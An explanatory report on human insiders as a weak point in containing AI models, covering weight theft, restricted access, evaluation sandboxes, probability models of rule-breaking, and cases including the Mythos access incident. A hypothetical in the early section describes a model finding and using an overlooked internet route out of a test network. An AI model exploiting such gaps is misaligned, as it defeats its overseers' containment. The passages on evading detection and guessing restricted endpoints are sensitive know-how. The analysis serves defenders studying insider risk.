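# Careless and contrarian insiders as a weak point in AI model containment

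## What model containment is and who counts as an insider

Model containment is the set of measures an AI company uses to keep a model, its weights and its actions within limits the company has set. Companies contain models for two main reasons. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, are expensive to train, and competitors would like to get one for free. Some can also help a user do serious harm, for instance in a cyberattack or in work on a biological weapon, so a developer that has built safeguards against such uses wants to keep the model where those safeguards apply. Much of the effort goes into keeping out hackers and foreign intelligence services. But insiders hold the passwords, configure the servers and approve the exceptions, and occasionally one of them makes a mistake, gets curious, or decides that a rule is not worth following.

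### What containment protects

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between nodes in a neural network, the web of simple computing units that makes up a current model. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly and produces a very large file. Anyone who has this file, suitable chips and a description of how the numbers fit together can run the model on their own or rented machines.

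A 2024 study on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Those models are now old and prices have changed, but someone who steals a model's weights still avoids the high cost of training it.

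Once someone has copied a model's weights, nobody can recall the copy, and the company cannot switch it off, update it or watch what people do with it. The original stays in place, so the company may not notice the copying, and the person with the copy can make more. Some safeguards, such as the filters that screen questions and answers, run on the company's own servers and stay behind. Other safeguards are trained into the weights, and a new owner can often undo those with a little further training. Websites can take down posted copies, but Bengio and colleagues point out that while this hinders casual users, a determined one can find a copy that somebody saved earlier.

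RAND expected frontier weights to run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised transfer easier to spot. A model's architecture, the plan of its structure, is small enough for an engineer to memorise. Insiders therefore rarely leak weights through a casual remark, but a colleague who wants a spare copy can still put one on a badly protected server. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the routes an attacker could use.

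Containment also protects access to a restricted model. A company can let people use a model through an app or a programming interface while keeping the weights on its own machines, and it can limit use to its own staff or a few selected organisations. This containment fails when an unauthorised person uses the model, or when an authorised user does something with it that the company has forbidden. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists employees and contractors with privileged access as a threat because they could use an advanced internal model for large-scale cyberattacks or bioweapons development without taking any files home. A company can withdraw access, but it cannot take back stolen weights or anything a user has already got out of the model. A user with enough questions and answers can train an imitation of the model on them. RAND lists this technique,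 called distillation, among the ways to steal weights, so a leak of access can turn into something like a leak of weights.

Containment also means limiting what a running model can reach. Many models now work as agents, running code, opening web pages and sending messages. Developers restrict them by sandboxing, for example by blocking internet access or preventing changes to the computer's files. The restriction matters most in an evaluation environment, the set of computers on which a company or an outside tester tries out a model's dangerous abilities. If a tester asks a model to break into a pretend company and the network has a route to real ones, containment has failed, even though the weights have not moved and only authorised people have had access to the model. Bengio and colleagues note that sandboxing does not suit every application, since some systems have to act in the world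 to be useful. For those systems, somebody has to decide what the model may access, and that person can decide badly.

The three are worth keeping apart because protection for one may do nothing for another. RAND's study, the standard reference on the subject, covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and excludes misuse through legitimate interfaces. A company could guard its weights very well by that standard and still leave a test network open to the internet.

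Openly released models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are outside the scope of this report because anyone can download their weights, so an insider who copies them has only copied something public. Any unreleased models the same developers have are still in scope.

### Who is inside

*Defining Insider Threats*, by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. Its examples include employees, contractors, vendors, custodians and repair staff. At an AI company, this definition covers researchers and engineers, contractors, the staff of cloud providers and other partners, and the outside testers who get a model before its release. It can also cover people at a separate organisation that runs the model on its own machines, which is one of the five settings in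 which RAND considered the protection of model weights.

For containment, an insider is anyone with authorised access, whether or not they have done anything wrong. Martin, a researcher in protective security, and Mercer, of the Alan Turing Institute, use the word more narrowly in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. That definition leaves out the great majority of staff, who never do. They also apply it to AI systems, since a company can give an AI system access and the system can misuse it. That is a real but separate problem, and this report is about human insiders.

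Such definitions affect how many insider incidents are counted. Verizon's *VERIS Actors*, which sets out the categories the telecoms company uses in its yearly count of data breaches, puts partners in a separate group and former employees with outsiders. If a contractor's firm mislays a password, that is therefore an insider case under CISA's definition but may not be one in Verizon's figures. Definitions also differ in the harms they cover. CISA's includes workplace violence, which has little to do with whether a model stays contained. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the agency's Insider Threat Mitigation Guide still includes workplace violence after its revision on 9 September 2026.

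### Careless, contrarian and malicious

Insiders who break a control differ in whether they do so knowingly and in what they want. A careless insider breaks or weakens a control without intending to. A contrarian insider breaks one knowingly, out of curiosity or because they are convinced the rule is wrong, and not for money or a foreign employer. A malicious insider means to steal, sabotage or spy, whether for gain, for revenge or on behalf of someone else.

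The contrarian does not fit properly into CISA's official scheme, which divides insider threats mainly into unintentional and intentional ones. Unintentional threats include accidents and negligence, and CISA describes negligent insiders as people who generally know the security policies and choose to ignore them. It describes intentional insiders as acting for personal benefit or from a personal grievance. An employee who publishes a restricted model because they sincerely believe the public ought to have it is neither negligent nor acting out of self-interest. *Actor Variables*, part of the documentation for the scheme that Verizon uses, has a finer list of motives, with separate entries for convenience, fun or curiosity, ideology, a grudge, financial gain and espionage, and it lets the analyst choose more than one.

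The distinction matters when a company chooses a remedy. *Malicious Insider Threats*, an overview from a research centre at the University of Nebraska Omaha, suggests better training and procedures against honest mistakes, and better engagement with workers against negligence. By the same reasoning, training would do little to stop someone who knows the rule and rejects it. A search for debts and foreign contacts would also be unlikely to identify someone whose only unusual trait is a strong opinion.

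Real people do not fit these categories so neatly. Suppose an engineer has to finish a training run by Friday. A colleague who could help is still waiting for access to the computers, so she gives him her password. She knows this is against the rules and wishes the company no harm. CISA's scheme would probably class her as negligent and therefore "unintentional", which is an odd word for a deliberate act. Convenience, from *Actor Variables*, fits better. She meant to break the rule but not to weaken the control, though she did weaken it, because her password is now on a second laptop and gives access to more than her colleague needed. She is therefore on the border between careless and contrarian. If she has come to think the password rule is pointless and ignores it every week, she is contrarian, because she is acting on a conviction, if a modest one.

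Suppose an outside tester is measuring how well a restricted model can hack. He builds a closed network but overlooks one machine that can still fetch software updates from the internet, and the model finds and uses that route. This tester is careless. If he had noticed the route and left it open to see what the model would do, he would be a contrarian. The network and the damage are the same in both cases, and the computer logs may be too. Only his state of mind differs, and an investigator will often have only his own account of it.

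The third case is a researcher who believes that no company should keep powerful models to itself. He copies some weights to a private drive and plans to publish them. Before he does, a stranger who professes the same beliefs offers to help with the release and pay his legal costs. The stranger works for a foreign intelligence service, which regards the researcher as a recruit, though he still believes he is acting on principle. Martin and Mercer allow for such cases by judging by degree how deliberately insiders act and how far an outside party manipulates, directs or coerces them. By these measures, the researcher moves from contrarian towards malicious within a few weeks. Martin and Mercer add that most known insiders turned harmful only after joining, as he did, and screening when he was hired could not have detected the change.

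The boundaries between the three types are blurred. The types are still useful, provided that anyone who reads a statistic about "negligent" or "malicious" insiders checks how the people who compiled it classified borderline cases like the engineer with the password.

### Levels of protection

RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it. Security level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or pick no particular target. SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, and SL5 most top-priority operations by the few most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders,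 although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2.

That placement is aimed at deliberate insiders, such as the disgruntled employee in RAND's example. Measures against carelessness start at lower security levels. SL1 includes basic security training, and SL2 includes drills to identify staff who don't follow the rules and training on the possible consequences of misconfiguration. RAND again does not address contrarian insiders separately.

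Three measures recur in discussions of insiders. Least privilege gives each person only the access their current task requires, and RAND asks for it from SL1. Vetting checks a person's background and suitability before they get access. The two-person rule requires two authorised people to approve or perform a sensitive action, and RAND introduces a version of it, multiparty authorisation, at SL3. The experts RAND consulted disagreed on how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

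They did come to agree that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort. This agreement reflects informed opinion rather than a count of incidents, and only 2 of the 32 people interviewed specialized in insider threats. The same study lists 38 ways to steal weights, many of which need no insider help, and warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what AI security most needs. Better personnel vetting made the agenda but not the ten items they scored as most important, which had a national deterrence strategy at the top and several hardware and software engineering projects further down. Vetting's absence from the top ten does not necessarily mean that they considered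 insiders a minor risk, since some of that engineering, such as a tamper-resistant module for holding weights, would hinder a thief on the staff as much as one outside.

Expert opinion thus leaves two possibilities open. One is that AI companies' technical defences are good, or soon will be, and people with access keep undoing them, which would make careless and contrarian insiders the weak point of model containment. The other is that the defences have so many other gaps that an attacker seldom needs an insider's mistake, which would make insiders one weak point among several.

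## Theory: why a few people can undo a strong system

Most people with access to a frontier model will never break an important control. But if enough people have access, probability alone suggests that a company can expect someone to break one eventually, and for some controls a single violation is enough to undo containment.

### The chance of at least one break

If n people have access and each independently has a chance p of breaking a control in a given year, by mistake or on purpose, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one does is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

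The following figures are invented to show how the formula behaves. Suppose 200 people have access and each has a 0.5% chance of breaking a control in a year. Each person would average only one lapse every 200 years, yet the company would have about a 63% chance of at least one break in the year. Training that halved everyone's chance would lower the company's risk to about 39%. Cutting access to 20 people, without changing anyone's behavior, would lower it to about 10%. This supports the principle of least privilege, because taking access away from nine people in ten is easier than making everybody ten times as careful.

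The formula isn't specific to people. If each of the 38 ways to steal weights that RAND lists had a 1% chance of succeeding in a year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 32%. So the formula can't show that insiders are weaker than the technical defences without real probabilities for both.

Some people are also riskier than others, which changes the remedy more than the total risk. Suppose 190 of the 200 each have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a break and the other ten each have an 8.1% chance, so that the average is still 0.5%. The chance of at least one break in a year is about 64%, almost the same as before. But taking access away from those ten would reduce it to about 17%. The company would first have to identify them, which is difficult because screening for a rare trait also flags many harmless people.

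People also don't act independently, because a bad deadline or an unpopular decision affects everyone at once. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody would break a control, and in the tenth everyone has a 5% chance of doing so. Each person's average chance is again 0.5%, but the chance of a break in a random year falls to about 10%, because the breaks are concentrated in the bad year, when at least one is practically certain.

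Another objection is that insiders also catch each other's mistakes. If each of the other 199 people has a 1% chance of noticing a given mistake in time, somebody notices about 86% of mistakes, and the yearly chance of an uncorrected one falls from 63% to about 13%. With only 20 people, fewer can notice a mistake, and the yearly chance is about 8%. On these assumptions, cutting access still helps, but much less than in the first calculation. It helps more with mistakes that can't be undone once noticed, such as publishing a model's weights.

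The formula also counts every break equally, whether it is a shared password or a stolen set of weights. If only one break in a hundred led to a serious loss, the original 200 people would have about a 1% chance of causing such a loss in a year.

### A second approver

If a sensitive action needs a second person's approval, an employee who wants to break the control must find a colleague who is also willing. If that colleague has an independent 0.5% chance of being willing, the chance for any one employee falls to 0.0025%, and the yearly chance across all 200 falls to about 0.5%.

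That result depends on the colleague looking at the request. If one colleague in ten approves whatever arrives, the yearly figure goes back up to about 10%, almost all of it from inattention rather than conspiracy. If employees can also choose whom to ask, someone who tries five colleagues in turn has roughly a 40% chance of reaching one who doesn't look, which raises the yearly figure to about a third. A company can prevent this by assigning the approver.

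The calculation is different for mistakes, because the approver only has to overlook a mistake for it to get through. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) gives the example of a checker who finds 70% of faults. Adding a second, independent checker would raise the rate to 91%. If an approver misses 30% of colleagues' mistakes, the yearly figure for 200 people falls only from 63% to about 26%. In theory, then, a two-person rule protects much better against a lone contrarian than against a careless colleague.

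Experiments can partly show how far real checkers fall short of independence. Cymek had volunteers search images for rare targets, in a task modelled on breast-cancer screening, either alone or as the first or second member of a pair. Second inspectors spent significantly less time searching when they could see the first inspector's marks, but showed no sign of slacking when they could not. Pairs still found more targets than individuals in both set-ups. An approver in a company is usually closer to the inspector who can see the marks, because the request itself shows that a colleague thinks the action is fine.

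Hospitals provide a rougher guide. Many require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in observational studies, nurses did the required check for anywhere from about half of doses to almost all. They often skipped it when they were busy or thought the risk was low. The comparison is imperfect because a nurse can go ahead without the second check, whereas software can refuse to act until someone clicks "approve". But software cannot make that person read the request. If half of all approvers did not read it, the yearly figure in the invented example would be about 39%.

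### Why more guards may not mean more security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could backfire. Engineers add backup parts assuming that a backup fails independently of the part it backs up, but guards know about each other, so their failures may not be independent.

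Extra guards can fail together. In extracts reprinted by Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan compares them to the engines of an airliner. An extra engine can keep the aircraft flying if the rest stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy the others. Engineers call a fault that disables every safeguard at once a common-mode error. Among guards, it could be a recruit who works for the attackers. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. That share is hard to interpret without knowing what proportion of the people with access were guards.

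A two-person rule is weaker when common causes affect both people. In the bad-year example, each person has a 5% chance of being willing to break the control, and so does the colleague they ask. The chance that some pair breaks it is about 39% in that year, or about 4% averaged over ten years. The ten-year average is eight times what it would be if approvers were independent and had the same average willingness. Shared pressure made it less likely in an average year that one person would break a control alone, but it makes it more likely that two people will break one together. For an AI company, the relevant case is a team that has collectively decided a restriction is silly.

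Guards can also relax because others are watching. Sagan calls this social shirking, and the inattentive approver is an example of it. His last mechanism is overcompensation, in which people respond to a new safeguard by taking more risk. He cites research on child-resistant aspirin caps, which led to more poisonings because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. By the same logic, an engineer might read a change less carefully because somebody else will review it.

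Sagan's argument shows that extra guards can reduce security. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) points out that whether they do depends heavily on the numbers assumed. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. When Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduced colleagues' effectiveness to 85% of its previous level, the force's effectiveness no longer collapsed. At 95%, it rose to nearly 100% and stayed there over almost the whole range he plotted. There was no public data showing which version was right.

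Bunn also argues that extra people can help against insiders. A very small team cannot spare two people for every critical task, and one traitor matters less among 20 guards than among five. He worries more about hurried hiring, which can weaken background checks, and cites interview evidence that this happened at some American nuclear plants after 2001.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* uses a computer simulation to study how the mechanisms interact in a guard force that grows whenever people feel insecure. Common-mode error made security fall as guards were added, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation did not cause a reversal by itself, but it left the system more exposed to common-mode error. The model assumes that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed while their number grows, so infiltration gets easier with each round of hiring. The simulation shows that Sagan's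 story is coherent, but not that it describes any actual site. A fast-growing AI company could check the assumption about supervision against its own staffing.

### When the most optimistic person decides

The argument so far takes p as given. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) offers a possible explanation for p in the case of contrarian insiders, even if everyone involved means well.

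In their model, each of several people can take some action alone, such as publishing a secret, and wants to do so only if it would do more good than harm. The action has a true value V that nobody knows. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is above zero acts. If V is negative, p is the chance that an error is large enough to push the estimate above zero, and the chance that somebody acts is again 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

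Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1. One person would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with 20 it is about 97%. As the group grows, its average estimate gets more accurate, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which gets further from the truth. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

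One example from Bostrom and colleagues is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge whether this did more harm than good. They are more confident that harm outweighed good in the case of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Austin expected the rabbits to do little harm, and many others could have imported them but had not.

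A restricted model fits the pattern of the unilateralist's curse well. Suppose 200 employees can copy its weights and disagree in good faith about whether the public should have them. Even if a large majority opposes release, one employee can make the weights public by uploading them. The curse is most severe for actions like this that nobody can undo. Leaking a secret training method is another example, since the company cannot make a competitor forget it.

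However, the model assumes that everyone who thinks release is right will act on that belief. Real employees risk their jobs, prosecution and their colleagues' trust, and many people obey rules they disagree with. If 16% of the 200 thought release was right and one in a hundred of those would act, the chance of a release would be about 27%. Colleagues also read the same documents and argue with each other, so their errors are not independent. These discussions may dissuade a lone optimist, but they may also persuade the whole team that release is right.

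Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. One way is to require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In a version of the model where the true value is drawn from a bell curve around zero, the best rule is to act only if one's estimate exceeds 0.54 when two people could act, and 1 when four could. Another way is to defer to a vote or an existing institution while continuing to disagree, or to "comply in action, defy in thought". For an AI company's employee, the obvious institution is the company's release process. But a contrarian may believe that this process is the problem, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that the procedures people defer to can be biased.

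The curse can also produce too much secrecy. When everyone has to agree, the most pessimistic person decides. Suppose publishing a safety flaw would do good, with V at +1, and five people must all approve. With the same errors as before, at least one wrongly blocks publication about 58% of the time. Adding approvers makes a harmful release less likely, but it also makes a useful one more likely to be blocked. Sometimes everyone benefits when one party acts alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that if a single state found a way to align AI systems with human intentions and shared it, others would probably adopt it.

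Daniel Ellsberg is the hard case for the principle. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his cleared colleagues presumably thought he should not, so a rule of deferring to them would have kept him quiet. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly favour their principle, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, uses this against them. They suggest that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that some push the other way may have helped. The second point limits how far a company can apply the theory, because pressing staff to conform could make matters worse if they are already afraid to speak up, even though the curse is real.

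### How shortcuts become the standard

The calculations above also assume that p stays the same from year to year. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster gives a reason to expect p to rise.

Vaughan found in the archives that NASA had a clear procedure for deciding on launches and followed it consistently, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She had expected to find managers who knowingly broke rules to meet a schedule. But NASA's idea of an acceptable risk had changed. Hot gas had been damaging the O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of the booster rockets. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) notes that engineers had seen erosion of the primary seals on 14 of the previous 24 missions. NASA rated the seals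 as parts whose failure would probably destroy the shuttle or kill people, yet it repeatedly waived the launch restriction that came with the rating, and each safe return made the next waiver look more reasonable.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard. The mistake is partly statistical. If every flight had a 4% chance of ending in disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen about 38% of the time, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence against a risk of that size. An AI company that has left a test network loosely configured for a year without incident may have no better evidence that the setup is safe.

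Normalisation also makes it harder to distinguish contrarian insiders from careless ones. An engineer who lends a colleague her password knows that she is breaking a rule, but someone who joins the team a year later may learn password-sharing as normal practice. A hospital worker interviewed for *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out* recalled a clinician who at first found the hospital's process for obtaining blood for transfusion oddly loose, but who said that after a while you just accept it.

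This raises p in the formula for everyone at once. If the yearly chance per person drifted from 0.5% to 1%, the chance of at least one break among 200 people would rise from 63% to about 87%. Approvers can drift too, from looking at most requests to looking at few. The company may not notice, because people stop reporting what they have come to regard as normal. Sedlar and colleagues cite a study of shuttle missions in which reports of anomalies declined before both the Challenger disaster and the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. The study attributed the decline to people getting used to the anomalies, not to engineers fixing them. A fall in security reports could therefore mean either that there are fewer problems or that people have gotten used to them.

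Sagan accepts much of Vaughan's history but thinks it leaves out why the engineers and managers did not insist on more time. His answer, in the passages Farnam Street reprints, is overcompensation. Each joint had a second O-ring as a backup. Four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them of this backup, but the cold stiffened both rings. The two explanations are compatible. Vaughan's suggests having outsiders review exceptions that staff no longer notice, and Sagan's suggests not relaxing one control because another exists.

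Some writers already apply the idea to AI. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) discusses Johann Rehberger's essay on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read. Willison worries that nobody will care without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm.

The concept has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 papers that apply it to high-risk industries and found the literature mostly conceptual. Investigators also tend to look for normalised shortcuts after an accident, when they are easy to find. Studies that start from a disaster cannot show how many similar shortcuts never led to one, or how many of the neglected rules were not worth keeping.

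## Case reports: models and code exposed through staff, contractors and partners

The theory depends on the chance that any one insider breaks a control, and nobody has published that figure for an AI company. A small number of incidents are public, ranging from model weights posted on a message board to a menu that listed the wrong models.

### Two early leaks of weights

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, for non-commercial research by applicants it approved case by case. Approved researchers downloaded the weights to their own machines, and after that, only the licence terms restricted further copying. About a week later, someone posted a link on the anonymous message board 4chan that let anyone download all the models. Meta didn't need a detection system to discover the leak, because the link was public and one user suggested adding it to Meta's own LLaMA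 code page.

Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and it asked websites to take down copies of the weights. Nobody has publicly established who posted them or why. It may have been an approved researcher or someone who had been passed a copy.

The harm is hard to assess. Less than five months later, Meta let almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2, so it can't have much regretted wide access. But the leak isn't responsible for every benefit of LLaMA's spread. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) credits the February release with letting a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors start work on large language models. The approved channel could have made that possible without the leak.

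In January 2024 an anonymous account posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that Mistral, a French AI company, offered only through its own servers. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that miqu was Mistral's and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. Mistral had given selected customers the weights of an older model built on Llama 2, and the employee had leaked a compressed copy with a watermark, which can help a company trace a leak but not prevent it.

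Mensch did not publicly name the customer or the employee, and his is the only account of the motive. A young company would also prefer this account, since an eager fan leaking an old model sounds better than the theft of a current one. If he was right, the employee was a mildly contrarian insider, and a background check would probably have found nothing.

Both developers had already put the weights on machines they didn't control, so the leaks are evidence about partners more than about a company's own staff.

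### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. To give defenders a head start, the company gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations under its Project Glasswing programme. A handful of people in a private online forum were using the model on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published two weeks later.

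The forum was a Discord chat channel whose members look for information about unreleased models. Slashdot, a technology news site, reprinted longer passages from Bloomberg's story, in which the source says one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. This person had permission to use Anthropic's models, and the software for evaluating them, through a company they had done contract work for. Bloomberg withheld the company's name for security reasons.

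The group still had to find the model, so its members made an educated guess at the online address, based on the format Anthropic had used for other models. They knew this format from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that works with several AI developers on training. The guess would presumably have been useless if Anthropic or its vendor had checked whether this contractor was allowed to use each specific model. The source also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models. If so, a permission meant for particular evaluation work covered far more than the work needed, which is what least privilege is supposed to prevent.

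The group was able to use the model but, as far as anyone has reported, did not obtain its weights. Its members used Mythos regularly for the next two weeks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) recounts that they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof. Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Anthropic had noticed the group before the journalists called.

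That may be because the group tried to avoid detection by Anthropic. According to the source, its members wanted to play with new models, not cause havoc. They avoided requests related to cybersecurity and tried tasks such as building simple websites. A company that looks only for dangerous requests will miss unauthorised users like these, so it also needs to check who is using the model.

If the stated motive is true, the contractor closely fits the description of a contrarian insider, being curious, aware of the rule and not after money. The other members were outsiders using an insider's access. But the account of the motive comes from one unnamed person who feared reprisal, and a group that meant harm would have had strong reason to give the same account. Bloomberg's documents and the demonstration are much better evidence of the group's access than of its intentions. Even if everyone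 in the channel was harmless, Anthropic had no control over whom they might invite next.

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, said in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that a leak was "bound to happen". He reckoned that thousands of people at the partner companies could probably use the model. If 3,000 people each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting someone in, the chance that at least one would do so is 95%. However, the Discord group reportedly got in through a contractor who evaluated models, not through a Glasswing partner, so a shorter partner list might not have prevented the leak. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but his only evidence was how easily the group had done it.

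The reported route depended on a contractor willing to break the rules, an earlier breach of Mercor, a guessable address and an overly broad permission. *Mythos Inside*, a reconstruction by the security blog Breached.company, argues that every part of the route was a known and documented kind of failure. On this account, the contractor was the hardest part for Anthropic to fix in advance. The company could have changed the address format after the Mercor breach, or narrowed the permission, without having to judge anyone's character.

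Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so the public doesn't know how many people used the model, whether the contractor kept their access, or whether the vendor's logs support the story about simple websites.

### Drafts, source code and a menu

Mythos's existence was already public when the group gained access to the model. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune had revealed it in late March 2026, after Anthropic left details of the model in a database that anyone could open. The people with access were the staff who prepared the company's web pages, and the material included a draft announcement. Outsiders noticed the exposure before Anthropic did, and the company attributed it to human error in setting up its publishing system.

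A few days later Anthropic released an update to Claude Code, its programming tool. The update included a file that let readers reconstruct the tool's source code, roughly half a million lines. An outside researcher spotted the file within hours, and copies of the code spread faster than Anthropic could remove them. Anthropic again blamed human error, this time in packaging the release, and said the release exposed no customer data or credentials. The code showed competitors how the company directs its model in a commercial product, but it did not contain the model. Anthropic has not said publicly which checks should have caught either mistake, or whether anyone skipped them.

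OpenAI had a similar slip in April. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that a list of internal models had appeared in the menu of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, for some customers on Pro accounts. The list included GPT-5.5 and several other unreleased models. A Reddit user took screenshots, and OpenAI removed the list within hours, according to Kocpc, a technology site. The user guessed that staff had accidentally sent an internal test set-up to the public version. The guess is plausible, but OpenAI does not seem to have confirmed it. It is also unclear how many people got an answer from any of the models before the list disappeared.

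GPT-5.4 had also leaked before its release. Within about a week, two proposed changes to Codex's public code mentioned it by name, and an OpenAI employee posted a screenshot of it and then deleted the post. eWeek's *OpenAI Accidentally Leaks GPT-5.4 (And We Tested It)* adds that the employee joked to its reporter, "You saw nothing". The joke suggests that at least some staff thought an early sighting of a model's name was harmless, and they were probably right. GPT-5.5 itself came out within days of the menu mistake, and the chief executive was already hinting at it. But the same mistake can put a restricted model in the menu.

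These are the clearest cases of carelessness in the public record, and the losses were small. They also show that a company's statement of "human error" explains little. It could mean that one tired person ticked the wrong box, which would make that person a careless insider, or that a whole team worked for months with a release process that had no check in it, which is closer to a badly designed system.

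### A theft for gain

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software that helps the chips in its data centres run AI efficiently. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about those data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded them to a personal cloud account for almost a year, starting in May 2022. Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network, but Ding copied the contents of the files into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

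Google noticed Ding in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second account. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google learned only at the end of the month that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of an AI company. Its investigators then searched his history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun some 19 months before. They also found camera footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. The indictment does not allege that the colleague knew about the theft, and scanning the badge may have seemed a small favour, but it made a malicious insider harder to spot.

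Prosecutors eventually charged Ding with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, and a jury convicted him of all 14 on 29 January 2026. The documents ran to more than 2,000 pages and described Google's custom chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The trade secrets listed there did not include model weights. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, shared or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

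In a June ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria saw "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his new company (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). In August he threw out the seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The theft convictions stand (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). Chhabria then sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release, a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

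Ding counts as a malicious insider with or without the espionage convictions. But a count of state-backed insiders would have included him in January and would have had to drop him by September.

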